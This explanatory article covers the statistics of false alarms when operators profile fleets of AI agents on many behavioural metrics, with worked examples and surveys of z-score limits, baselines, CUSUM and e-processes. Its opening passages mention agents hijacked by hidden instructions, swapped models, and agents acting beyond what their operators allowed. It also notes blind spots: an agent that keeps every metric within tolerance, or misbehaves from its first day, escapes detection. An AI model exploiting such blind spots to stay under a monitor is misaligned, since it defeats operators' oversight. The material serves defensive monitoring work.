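# False alarms when many AI agents are profiled on many behavioural metrics

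## What is a behavioural profile of an AI agent, and what counts as a false alarm?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions over many steps. It may search files, run code, send messages or make payments, mostly by calling other software, known as tools. A company can run thousands of agents at once, and the agents that one operator monitors together are called its fleet. A few of them may misbehave. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a document that an agent reads, or replaced the agent's model, or the agent may carry out its task in ways its operator never allowed. The operator wants to find these agents without reading everything the fleet produces.

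An AI agent's behavioural profile is a set of metrics compared with a range of normal values called the baseline. The operator uses these metrics to summarise the agent's activity over some period, such as how often it calls tools and what share of requests it refuses. When a metric leaves its normal range, the monitoring system raises an alert, and somebody reviews the agent. An alert on an agent that is not misbehaving is a false alarm. Monitoring a large fleet on many metrics requires so many comparisons that chance alone will push some metrics outside their normal range.

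### From logs to an alert

Profiling starts with a log of what the agents do. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a common format for such logs, modelled on the systems security teams already use to profile human users. The software that runs an agent emits a signed record of each action, a collector verifies the records and passes them on, and an analyser computes baselines and sends alerts to a security team. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sharif first posted it in April 2026 as an individual submission, and it is not a standard.

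The next step turns the log into metrics over a fixed window of time. The right metrics depend on the agent's job. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for customers who run agents, suggests metrics such as the volume of email sent for a customer-support agent and the number of commands executed for a coding agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a "behavioural fingerprint" as the set of an agent's behavioural attributes, each paired with its value over a window W. For a trading agent over 30 days, the fingerprint might include a 95th-percentile response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000. A short window makes these values noisy and produces more false alarms, while a long one delays detection.

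The operator then needs a baseline. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent, including tool selection, task completion and how often the agent hands a case to a human. Sharif's draft requires two baselines, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days, because an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour gradually could shift the short baseline with it. The draft also compares each agent with a peer group that has the same purpose or role.

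A monitor can fail when its baseline comes from the wrong agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor calibrated on agents running one small open model, Qwen2.5, and then used on agents running another, Llama 3.1, with matched tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated healthy from failing runs no better than chance. Recalibrating it on Llama 3.1 restored most of its accuracy.

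With a baseline in hand, the analyser can express each new value as a distance from normal:

z = (value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a metric ordinarily varies, so dividing by it to get z puts milliseconds, dollars and percentages on one scale. In a worked example from Ramil and colleagues, an agent's response time has a baseline mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. A reading of 280 milliseconds gives z = 80/15, or about 5.3. This is above their alarm limit of 3, so the agent's owner receives an alert. A reading of 230 milliseconds, with z = 2, would not have triggered one.

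If a metric follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a limit on z gives a known false alarm rate. A well-behaved agent exceeds z = 2 about 2.3% of the time and z = 3 about 0.13% of the time, and both figures double if unusually low values also raise alerts. Many metrics don't follow a normal distribution. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 2 for most metrics but 3 for timing, where occasional very slow runs stretch the upper tail. It flags quality scores only when they are low and resource use only when it is high.

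Boston and colleagues leave a run out of the mean and standard deviation when they compare it with the rest of the fleet. Including it can make an alert impossible in a small group, because an extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. In a group of ten that includes the run being tested, no value can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 3 would never trigger an alert.

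AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3, again after two to four weeks of baseline data. This guidance is about costs, though its metrics include tool-call frequency and tokens per session (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). For behaviour in general, AWS recommends a service that learns the normal range of each metric. Sharif's draft combines several components into a weighted score between 0 and 1 instead of using z.

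Finally, the alert goes to a reviewer, often after sorting. AWS sends behavioural anomalies to human review and performance problems to automated investigation. Boston and colleagues sorted findings by severity. In 220 runs of a synthetic auditing task, fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking. This greatly reduced how much people had to read, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the monitors could not distinguish the errors the researchers had planted from clean documents.

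Ramil and colleagues prove, within their model, that a tampered agent escapes detection exactly when every monitored metric stays within its tolerance. Adding metrics and tightening tolerances therefore limits what a tampered agent can do undetected, but also makes it easier for a well-behaved agent to set off an alert.

### Checking every output instead

The main alternative to profiling is per-output checking, in which a rule, a classifier or another model judges every output or action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a classifier that evaluates each proposed action and blocks those that look harmful.

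A checker of this kind can stop an action before it happens, whereas a profile of a day's activity can only reveal a problem afterwards. But the checker has to judge every output. Profiling needs only a few comparisons per agent per day, however much the agent produces.

The two methods also miss different things. If an agent leaks one customer record among 1,000 ordinary outputs, its daily averages hardly change, and only a check on that output is likely to catch the leak. If an agent suddenly queries ten times as many customer records as usual, each query may look normal by itself, and the profile is more likely to catch the change. Sharif concedes that profiling cannot detect an agent whose behaviour is harmful but always within its baseline. For instance, if an agent misbehaves from its first day, the misbehaviour becomes part of its baseline.

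### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Four numbers describe how well any of these detectors works. *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for rogue agents, supplies all four for one of them, LLMJudge, which uses a language model as the judge. Scaled up to 10,000 cases, its results look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaving** | 773 | 37 | 810 |
| **Well-behaved** | 515 | 8,675 | 9,190 |

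*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are misbehaving (810 of 10,000, or 8.1%). The *detection rate*, called power in statistics and recall in studies of classifiers, is the share of misbehaving cases that raise an alert (773 of 810, or 95.4%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of well-behaved cases that raise an alert (515 of 9,190, or 5.6%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that fall on misbehaving cases (773 of 1,288, or 60%).

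So 5.6% of the well-behaved cases raise a false alarm, but 40% of the alerts are false. Both percentages count the same 515 cases, the first as a share of all well-behaved cases and the second as a share of all alerts. Published work sometimes confuses the two. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors fell on safe behaviour, and calls this a high false-positive rate. It is a share of alarms, which equals 100% minus precision, and the monitors' false-positive rates could be far lower.

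A high detection rate means little without knowing how many well-behaved cases the detector flags and what share of its alerts are false. StaticGuard, another detector in *StepShield*, caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the well-behaved ones, and 91% of its alerts were false.

### Two kinds of false alarm

Some false alarms happen by chance. An agent's metrics vary from day to day even when nothing about the agent or its work has changed, and occasionally one of them crosses the alarm limit. Other false alarms follow a real but harmless change, such as a new tool or a heavier workload. In these cases the measurement is correct, and the behaviour is unusual for that agent.

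Commercial products already make a similar distinction. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a jump in sign-ins. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong can choose "Confirm safe" to mark a false positive, and the system then avoids flagging similar activity. The reviewer can instead choose "Dismiss risk", which can mark a "benign true positive", and the system keeps flagging similar activity. Microsoft's examples of a benign true positive are a known penetration test (a mock attack a company arranges against its own systems) and the known activity of an approved application. It makes sense to keep flagging these, since a real attack could look much the same.

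Microsoft reserves "false positive" for mistaken detections. But for an operator looking for misbehaviour, alarms from chance fluctuations and from harmless changes are both false alarms, because reviewing them takes time and doesn't uncover a misbehaving agent. The two kinds need different remedies. A chance fluctuation has usually gone by the next day, and if the operator knows the metric's distribution, a higher limit reduces such alarms by a predictable amount. A harmless change can raise z to 10 and keep it there until the baseline catches up, so raising the limit from 3 to 4 doesn't stop the alarms. Such changes are common in working agents, and the normal distribution can't be used to predict how often they will occur.

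Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, show the second kind in a simulation of agents that learn from one another. They set fixed alarm limits from an early period of normal activity. As the agents kept learning, the group's behaviour drifted outside those limits and set off repeated alarms, though no agent had done anything wrong.

### An invented fleet, and why the unit matters

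A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents serves as a numerical example. The operator computes 20 metrics for each agent and tests each metric once a day, for a total of 200,000 tests a day. The metrics are normally distributed and independent. Each agent produces 1,000 outputs a day, or 10 million across the fleet.

Ten of the agents are misbehaving, so the prevalence is one in 1,000, far below the 8.1% in *StepShield*. In each of the ten, the misbehaviour shifts a single metric by 4 standard deviations and leaves the other 19 unchanged. The shifted metric's z-scores scatter around 4 instead of 0, and on some days they fall below 3. Only ten of the 200,000 daily tests are on a metric shifted by misbehaviour.

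These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real deployment. Real metrics are correlated, since an agent that calls more tools will usually process more tokens, and many have skewed distributions. The fleet is also relatively easy to profile. A shift of 4 standard deviations is large, and the usual behaviour of the well-behaved agents never changes, so every false alarm among them is due to chance.

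If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator of this fleet needs to know what the rate applies to before estimating the number of false alarms. If it applies to each test, the operator should expect about 2,000 false alarms a day. If it applies to each agent-day, meaning one agent's activity over one day, the figure is about 100. If the monitor checks outputs and the rate applies to each output, it is about 100,000.

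A false-positive rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. An agent-day in this fleet contains 20 tests, any of which can raise an alert, so its false-positive rate is higher than that of a single test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports an example in which models acting as monitors judged a written chain of reasoning one step at a time, and a single flagged step meant the whole chain was flagged. The best monitor wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound chains and the worst about 82%. The risk of a false alarm grew with the length of the chain, though accumulation may not explain all of the false alarms, because the monitors also had to judge each step without seeing what followed.

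*E-valuator* (2025) avoids the problem by fixing the unit in advance as the trajectory, the agent's whole sequence of actions on a task. Its monitor scores every action, but its false alarm rate is the probability of flagging a successful trajectory as unsuccessful. For a team that reviews each flagged agent once a day, the corresponding unit is the agent-day.

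## How many alerts does a fleet raise when nothing is wrong?

Suppose none of the 10,000 agents in the invented fleet misbehaves on a given day, so every alert is false. The operator can predict how many metric alerts there will be, which determines the length of the alert list. The operator can also predict what share of the agents will have at least one alert, and therefore how many agents somebody has to review.

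### Two formulas for a single day

Let N be the number of agents, M the number of metrics per agent and a the false-positive rate per test. Then

expected false alerts = N × M × a

To see why, we can count each test as 1 if it raises an alert and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of one test is a, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so N × M tests add up to an average of N × M × a. For the general problem, *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* (2009) also treats the number of rejections as a sum of ones and zeros. If some metrics have higher false-positive rates than others, the operator adds up the separate rates.

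An agent avoids being flagged only if all M of its metrics stay within their limits. When the metrics are independent, the probability of this is (1 − a) multiplied by itself M times, and therefore

chance that a well-behaved agent is flagged = 1 − (1 − a)^M

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. Here, the set is one agent's tests for one day.

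For the fleet's 200,000 daily tests, with alerts for unusually low values as well as high ones, the two formulas give these results:

| Limit on z | False-positive rate per test | Metric alerts per day | Well-behaved agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.55% | 9,100 | 61% (about 6,060) |
| 3 | 0.27% | 540 | 5.3% (about 526) |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 13 | 0.13% (about 13) |

At a limit of 3, a single metric raises a false alert about once a year, but the whole fleet raises 540 every day. At a limit of 2, which AWS suggests for warnings, most of the fleet is flagged on any given day. Even at 4, the chance of a day without a false alert is about three in a million.

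Doubling the metrics to 40 doubles the expected number of alerts, from 540 to 1,080 at a limit of 3. The share of agents flagged at that limit rises from 5.3% to 10.2%. The share can't keep doubling, because each agent can be flagged at most once a day. At a limit of 2, it rises from 61% to 84%.

Splitting existing metrics into categories also increases the number to monitor. *Lumos* (Pool, Beyrami and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft monitored its calling applications, Skype and Teams. Engineers tracked hundreds of metrics and split them by customer, region, platform and dozens of other dimensions, which left them with thousands of series to watch and hundreds of alerts a month. If the operator of the invented fleet split each of its 20 metrics by five tools, each agent would have 100 metrics. At a limit of 3, the fleet would raise 2,700 false alerts and flag 24% of well-behaved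 agents each day.

If a metric follows a bell curve, raising the alert limit from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations halves the false-positive rate per test, which is enough to offset doubling the number of metrics. The chance of catching a shift of 4 standard deviations on a given day falls only from 84% to 79%. Bonferroni's correction and methods that control the false discovery rate choose such limits systematically. But many real metrics have tails that fall away more slowly than a bell curve's, so the same increase in the limit removes a smaller share of their false alarms.

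### Correlated metrics

The invented fleet's metrics are independent, but a real agent's metrics tend to rise and fall together. This correlation doesn't affect the expected number of metric alerts, because the first formula holds whether or not the metrics are independent. It does change how the alerts are distributed among the agents.

In the extreme case, all 20 metrics are copies of one another. An agent then has either 20 alerts or none, and its chance of being flagged is the same as for a single metric, 0.27%. In an intermediate case, the 20 metrics form four independent groups of five copies each. At a limit of 3:

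| Relation between an agent's metrics | Expected metric alerts | Expected agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 independent | 540 | 526 |
| Four groups of five copies | 540 | 108 |
| All 20 identical | 540 | 27 |

However the 20 metrics are correlated, the share of well-behaved agents that are flagged must be between 0.27% (the rate for one metric) and 5.4% (20 times that rate). The formula for independent metrics gives 5.3%, close to the maximum, so an operator who uses it will usually overestimate how many agents need a review, provided that the false-positive rate per test is right.

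Correlation also makes the daily total less predictable. With independent metrics, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 23 alerts, so nearly every day falls between 470 and 610. With identical metrics, the standard deviation is about 104. A reviewer who sees 20 alerts on one agent may also count them as separate pieces of evidence when they all repeat the same one.

Agents can also be correlated with each other. If they all depend on the same server, they all slow down when it does. If response times were perfectly correlated across the fleet, this metric would still raise 27 false alerts a day on average, but they would come 10,000 at a time, about once a year, with none in between.

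*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that watches about 800,000 series, such as processor use and response time, for signs that a software change has made a service slower. One code change can disturb many metrics, so the system merges anomalies that probably share a cause. In one month of data from Meta's largest PHP platform, a single merging step reduced the anomalies remaining at that stage from about 4,600 to 1,100. These anomalies had real causes, unlike the chance alerts in the invented fleet, but they show that clustering can make metric alerts far outnumber separate events.

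### Metrics that don't follow a bell curve

The figure of 540 assumes that every metric is normally distributed, but token use, one of the most common metrics for agents, is not. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents based on eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and some runs on the same problem differed by a factor of 30. The problems that took the most tokens also varied the most from run to run.

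Differences between tasks don't explain most of this variation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found only a modest correlation between token use and the difficulty that human experts assigned to a problem. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews several such studies, concludes that much of the variance is unrelated to the task. A daily total is steadier than a single run because it combines many tasks, but a few enormous runs can still dominate it.

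A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the metric follows a bell curve, is a simple model of such a metric. Take one with a moderate spread, where the value lies between about 0.4 and 2.7 times its median on 19 days out of 20 (the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5). If all 20 of the fleet's metrics looked like this, and the operator knew their means and standard deviations exactly, the daily alerts would be:

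| Limit on z | Bell curve | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,100 | 8,900 |
| 3 | 540 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,100 |

At a limit of 2, the skew lowers the number of false alerts slightly, because a metric that can't go below zero never raises an alert for being too low. Moving the limit from 3 to 4 removes 98% of the false alerts under a normal distribution but only about 63% under the log-normal, so an operator who uses the normal table to choose a limit of 4 will get nearly 90 times as many false alerts as expected. Taking the logarithm of the metric before computing z solves the problem completely in this example, but in practice it helps only to the extent that the logarithm is close to normal.

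Metrics that count rare events cause a different problem. Suppose one metric counts failed sign-ins, and a well-behaved agent has one every 20 days on average. If the failures are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A single failure gives z = 0.95/0.22, or about 4.2, so any day with a failed sign-in raises an alert, even at a limit of 4. This happens on 4.9% of agent-days, so this metric alone would produce about 490 false alerts a day, nearly as many as the other 19 together at a limit of 3.

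A somewhat more frequent event raises fewer false alarms. If the average is one failure every ten days, a single failure gives a z of 2.8, so an alert at a limit of 3 requires two failures on the same day, which happens on 0.5% of agent-days. With counts this small, the same limit can produce very different false-positive rates. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* deals with this by tuning each detection method separately for simulated counts averaging 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 a day, so that each raises one false alarm every 20 days.

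With a 14-day baseline, about half the agents will have no failed sign-ins during the baseline period, so their standard deviation is zero and z can't be computed. Public health departments have the same problem when they watch for outbreaks of uncommon illnesses. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, a study of data from New York City, raised the minimum standard deviation in its rule from 0.2 to 1.0. In the invented fleet, a minimum of 1.0 would mean that an agent needs four failed sign-ins in a day to cross a limit of 3. This removes nearly all the false alerts, but also any warning from two or three failures, which might be useful for some agents.

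### Baselines estimated from a few days

So far we have assumed that the operator knows each metric's true mean and standard deviation. Real operators estimate both from a limited number of days, with some error. *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (2006) reviews this problem in industrial quality control. Engineers in that field had long known that estimated limits behave differently from exact ones, but many studies still treated estimated limits as exact.

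If the baseline consists of n independent days from a normal distribution, the effect is easy to calculate. The new value varies around the true mean, and the baseline mean varies around it too, which increases the variance of the difference by a factor of 1 + 1/n. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation then replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails:

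z = √(1 + 1/n) × t

For a 14-day baseline the square root is 1.035, so a limit of 3 raises an alert when t is more than 3/1.035, or about 2.90, from zero. With 13 degrees of freedom this happens 1.24% of the time instead of 0.27%. The fleet's daily false alerts rise from 540 to about 2,490, and the share of well-behaved agents flagged rises from 5.3% to 22%. At a limit of 4, daily false alerts rise from 13 to about 390.

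AWS recommends two to four weeks of history and warns that detectors set up on too little produce false positives that erode confidence in the system. Even a 28-day baseline would produce about 1,300 false alerts a day at a limit of 3, more than twice the number in the ideal case. Twitter used a 14-day window when it tested each of its services' metrics daily, though with a more robust test than a simple z-score, according to *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017).

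The extra alerts come mostly from metrics whose standard deviation was underestimated. An estimate from 14 days is typically off by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, a limit of 3 standard deviations is really a limit of 2.4, and a well-behaved metric crosses it 1.6% of the time. An estimate 20% too high raises the real limit to 3.6 and lowers the rate to 0.03%. The low estimates therefore add far more alerts than the high ones remove. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that some control charts, the factory equivalent of these limits, will be too sensitive and others not sensitive enough, so an average false alarm rate doesn't show how a particular chart will behave. In the fleet, certain agents will keep appearing on the list merely because their baseline period was quiet.

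With 14 days of data, the operator can bring the false-positive rate per test back to 0.27% by widening the limit to about 3.8. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) calculates such corrections for a chart that tracks variability in samples of five measurements. Limits based on 50 or more baseline samples hardly differed from the ideal ones, but smaller baselines needed wider limits and still made very early false alarms more likely. Wider limits make real changes harder to detect.

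These calculations assume that each day is independent of the one before. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) tested alarm rules on more realistic data. They simulated 16 kinds of daily health data, with seasons, weekly patterns and added outbreaks, to represent more than 12,000 series that England's public health agency monitors. One rule compares each value with the mean of the previous seven and raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations above it. For independent, normally distributed values, the t distribution predicts false alarms on 1.5% of days, but the rule raised them on 7.8%. A version that left a two-day gap between those seven days and the day being tested raised them on 16.6%.

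The likely reason is that the researchers applied these rules to seven-day running totals. Neighbouring totals share six of their seven days, so the baseline values lie close together and their standard deviation is too small. An operator who smooths an agent's metrics with a rolling average would have the same problem. The percentages overstate the errors somewhat, because some of the days counted as false alarms fell during a simulated flu season or on a public holiday. The methods that modelled the counts and their seasons directly did better, but even the best of them raised false alarms on 1.9% of days. At that rate, the invented fleet would have 3,800 false alarms a day.

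### Alert counts from real systems

The first formula can be accurate when the false-positive rates put into it are accurate. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes detectors that assign each event a p-value, the probability of seeing something at least as unusual if nothing is wrong. A calculation like the one above gave a p-value threshold of about 0.0002 for an average of at most one alert a minute, and the detectors averaged 0.64 alerts a minute. A limit of one alert a minute at that threshold implies about 4,650 events a minute, so looser thresholds of 0.003 and 0.02 should have given at most 14 and 93 alerts a minute. The measured averages were about 14 and 50.

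England's health surveillance shows a larger gap between predicted and actual alarms. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service analyses over 12,000 series every day and raises about 100 alarms. It sets the limit at 3 standard deviations above the expected count. Under a bell curve, that would give about 16 alarms a day, or 32 because the service looks for two types of unusual activity. Some of the excess must come from real increases in illness, which often show up in local, regional and national series at once. But epidemiologists judged only one alarm in 1,000 important enough to act on, and another six in 1,000 worth monitoring.

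The formula gives little guidance where people set limits by hand. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of alerts from a large internet company with about 200,000 alert rules, the same as the number of daily tests in the invented fleet. More than 70% of the company's 200 or so systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day each. Some systems raised tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. These counts aren't directly comparable with the invented fleet's 540, because the company's rules run far more often than once a day and one rule can raise alerts on many machines. But chance had little to do with the count, which the researchers blamed on fixed thresholds within the range of normal variation, duplicate rules written by different engineers, and scheduled restarts that set off the same alerts every night.

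Large systems can keep the number of alerts low by filtering heavily after the first test. At Meta, the first test found 3.96 million apparent changes in one month on the PHP platform, including repeat detections of the same change, and Yoon and colleagues' system reported 217 of them to developers. Discarding changes that soon went away by themselves removed 99.7% of the detections. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, call this a 99.7% false-positive rate, though it is a share of detections.

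eBay monitored several million series, and *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay* (2020) reports only 164 alerts over ten weeks from its first stage of detection, of which 67 were valid. With a second stage that filtered and ranked the anomalies, 106 of 118 alerts over nine weeks were valid. A daily test of even one million series at 3 standard deviations would have produced 2,700 false alerts a day under a bell curve, so eBay's system must have been far more selective than that.

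## Why do false alarms accumulate when agents are watched continuously?

The number of false alarms depends on how many agents and metrics an operator watches, and for how long. At a limit of 3, a well-behaved agent in the invented fleet has a 5.3% chance of raising an alert on any one day. If the days are independent, its chance of raising none in 30 days is 0.947³⁰, or about 20%. So about 80% of the well-behaved agents, roughly 8,000, will raise at least one false alarm within a month. Over a year, the average well-behaved agent raises false alarms on about 19 days, and its chance of raising none is about three in a billion, so having raised an alert at some point is hardly evidence against an agent.

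Real days are not fully independent, because agents with unusually quiet baseline periods are flagged repeatedly. The month's false alarms therefore fall on fewer agents than they would if the days were independent.

### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the average wait until the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. If days are independent, it equals 1 divided by the daily false alarm rate, which is 19 days for an agent in this fleet. Half of the agents have their first false alarm within 13 days, but a few very long waits pull up the average.

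Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, set the average run length against the detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the alarm. A higher limit lengthens both. In the table below, the delay counts only alerts on the shifted metric and includes the day of the alert:

| Limit on z | Average run length of a well-behaved agent | Average delay, shift of 4 | Average delay, shift of 1 |
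|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 days | 1.2 days | 44 days |
| 4 | 2.2 years | 2 days | 2 years |
| 5 | 239 years | 6.3 days | 86 years |

For the large shifts in the invented fleet, raising the limit from 3 to 4 is well worth it, because it makes false alarms about 40 times rarer and adds less than a day of delay. No limit works well for a shift of 1 standard deviation. At a limit of 3, a false alarm on one of the agent's other metrics will usually come before the true alarm on the shifted metric.

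A long average run length can also hide early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, notes that controlling the average run length restricts only the average, so a false alarm may still be certain to happen eventually, and much of the risk may fall at the start. In an extreme case, a monitor that has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm on its first day, and otherwise raises one after 2,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days.

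### Why a 5% test stops being a 5% test

An ordinary statistical test set to a 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate only if somebody fixes the number of observations in advance and runs the test once. A monitor that repeats the test after every new observation, and raises an alert at the first significant result, has many chances to produce a false positive. The risk grows more slowly than it would for independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data. For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests increases without limit.

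A rolling window doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating, because once the window has moved on completely, the test runs on new data and has a fresh chance of a false alarm. An operator who knew in advance how many times the test would run could divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among those runs, but continuous monitoring has no planned last run.

### CUSUM: adding up small departures

A daily limit on z ignores the previous days. Five days in a row at z = 2 raise no alert at a limit of 3, though together they are strong evidence of a change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. For upward shifts, the rule is

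new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − k)

The monitor subtracts an allowance k each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. It raises an alert when the total crosses a limit h. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, the best k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, and a common default is 0.5, which targets a shift of 1 standard deviation. Here is a short run with k = 0.5 and h = 4.8, in which the metric shifts upwards on day 3:

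| Day | z | z − 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.5 (alert) |

No single day comes near z = 3, but the total crosses its limit on day 8. Without the floor at zero, a long run of low values would leave the total far below zero and delay the alert.

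A pair of such sums, one for each direction, raises a false alarm on a healthy metric about every 370 days on average. That is the same rate as with a daily limit of 3, so the fleet would still have about 540 false alarms a day. But CUSUM catches a shift of 1 standard deviation in about 10 days on average, instead of 44. It is slightly slower for a shift of 4, at about two days instead of 1.2. In a small simulation in *GeomHerd* (2026), CUSUM also detected a slow drift sooner, with a median delay of 28 steps compared with 49 for a limit on single values at the same false alarm rate.

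Shin and colleagues write CUSUM as a product. Each observation multiplies a running total by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation would be after the change than before it. The total restarts from 1 whenever it falls below 1. If the operator knows the metric's distribution before and after the change, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. Operators rarely know how misbehaviour will change a metric, so in practice they can usually only approximate this optimum.

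### E-processes: evidence as a bet

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an operator can check at any time without raising the false-positive rate. It can be understood as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that an agent is behaving normally.

Suppose a normal agent's metric is above its median on half of days. Each day, the gambler stakes half of the money on "above". A day above the median multiplies the money by 1.5, and a day below multiplies it by 0.5. If the agent is normal, the bet is fair, because the two multipliers average 1. If the metric has moved upwards, days above the old median become more common and the money tends to grow. Eight days above the old median in a row turn $1 into $25.63.

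Ville's inequality gives the alarm limit. If the bets are fair, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 1/a is at most a. For a = 5%, the monitor raises an alert at $20. Suppose many gamblers each start with $1 and stop on reaching $20. Fair bets can't raise their average above $1, and no gambler's money can fall below zero. If more than 5% of them reached $20, their money alone would push the average above $1.

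The guarantee covers every moment at once, so looking more often does not weaken it. However, *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that Ville's inequality does not by itself allow an analyst to change the later experiment or the betting scheme midway.

*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents train models, runs one e-process on each training run and notes that the expected number of false alarms is therefore at most the number of runs times a. In the invented fleet, one e-process per agent at a = 5% would falsely flag at most 500 of the 10,000 agents on average, however long the monitoring lasted. With the daily limit of 3, the operator would flag about 8,000 in a month. If each agent has a separate e-process for each of its 20 metrics, the operator can keep the same bound by raising the e-process limit from 20 to 400. Statistical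 corrections can also combine the evidence values from e-processes across many agents.

This slows detection, especially of late changes. After 30 normal days, 15 above the median and 15 below, the gambler has about 1.3 cents left. Reaching $20 would then take 19 days in a row above the median, instead of eight from the start. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes how Shin and colleagues solve this. They start a new e-process at every time step to look for a change that began then, and combine these e-processes into an "e-detector".

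An e-detector guarantees a minimum average time to the first false alarm (the average run length), but it doesn't bound the chance of ever raising one. Ramdas proves that it also limits the early risk. With an alarm limit of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b. A daily monitor with a limit of 1,000 therefore has at most a 3% chance of a false alarm in its first 30 days.

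An operator with enough past data can choose a less cautious limit. *E-valuator* takes the highest evidence value from each of several successful agent trajectories and sets the limit near the top of those values. Keeping the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful trajectories. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the calibrated limit can detect more, but its guarantee holds only with high probability over the calibration sample, so an unlucky sample can break it.

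### A direct comparison

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared three of these methods on identical data. Each had to detect when an AI judge, a model that scores other models' answers, had changed its standards. Li used two datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2, which contains assistants' answers, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items for each dataset. After every five items, the current judge re-scored one of 200 fixed items, and the methods tracked the gap between its score and the human rating. In streams where Li changed the judge, the change came at item 300.

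The rolling z-test re-tested the recent gaps after each new score at a fixed 5% level, which Li describes as standard industry practice. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, had a limit calibrated on 60 separate streams without drift to give false alarms on 10% of them. The e-process also had a 10% bound, but needed no calibration streams. In each cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR:

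| | Rolling z-test | Page-Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Streams without drift that raised a false alarm** | 75% / 67% | 8% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
| **Detected: more lenient judge version** | 73% / 83% | 8% / 40% | 97% / 83% |
| **Detected: stricter scoring prompt** | 73% / 83% | 65% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| **Detected: large artificial shift** | 73% / 83% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |

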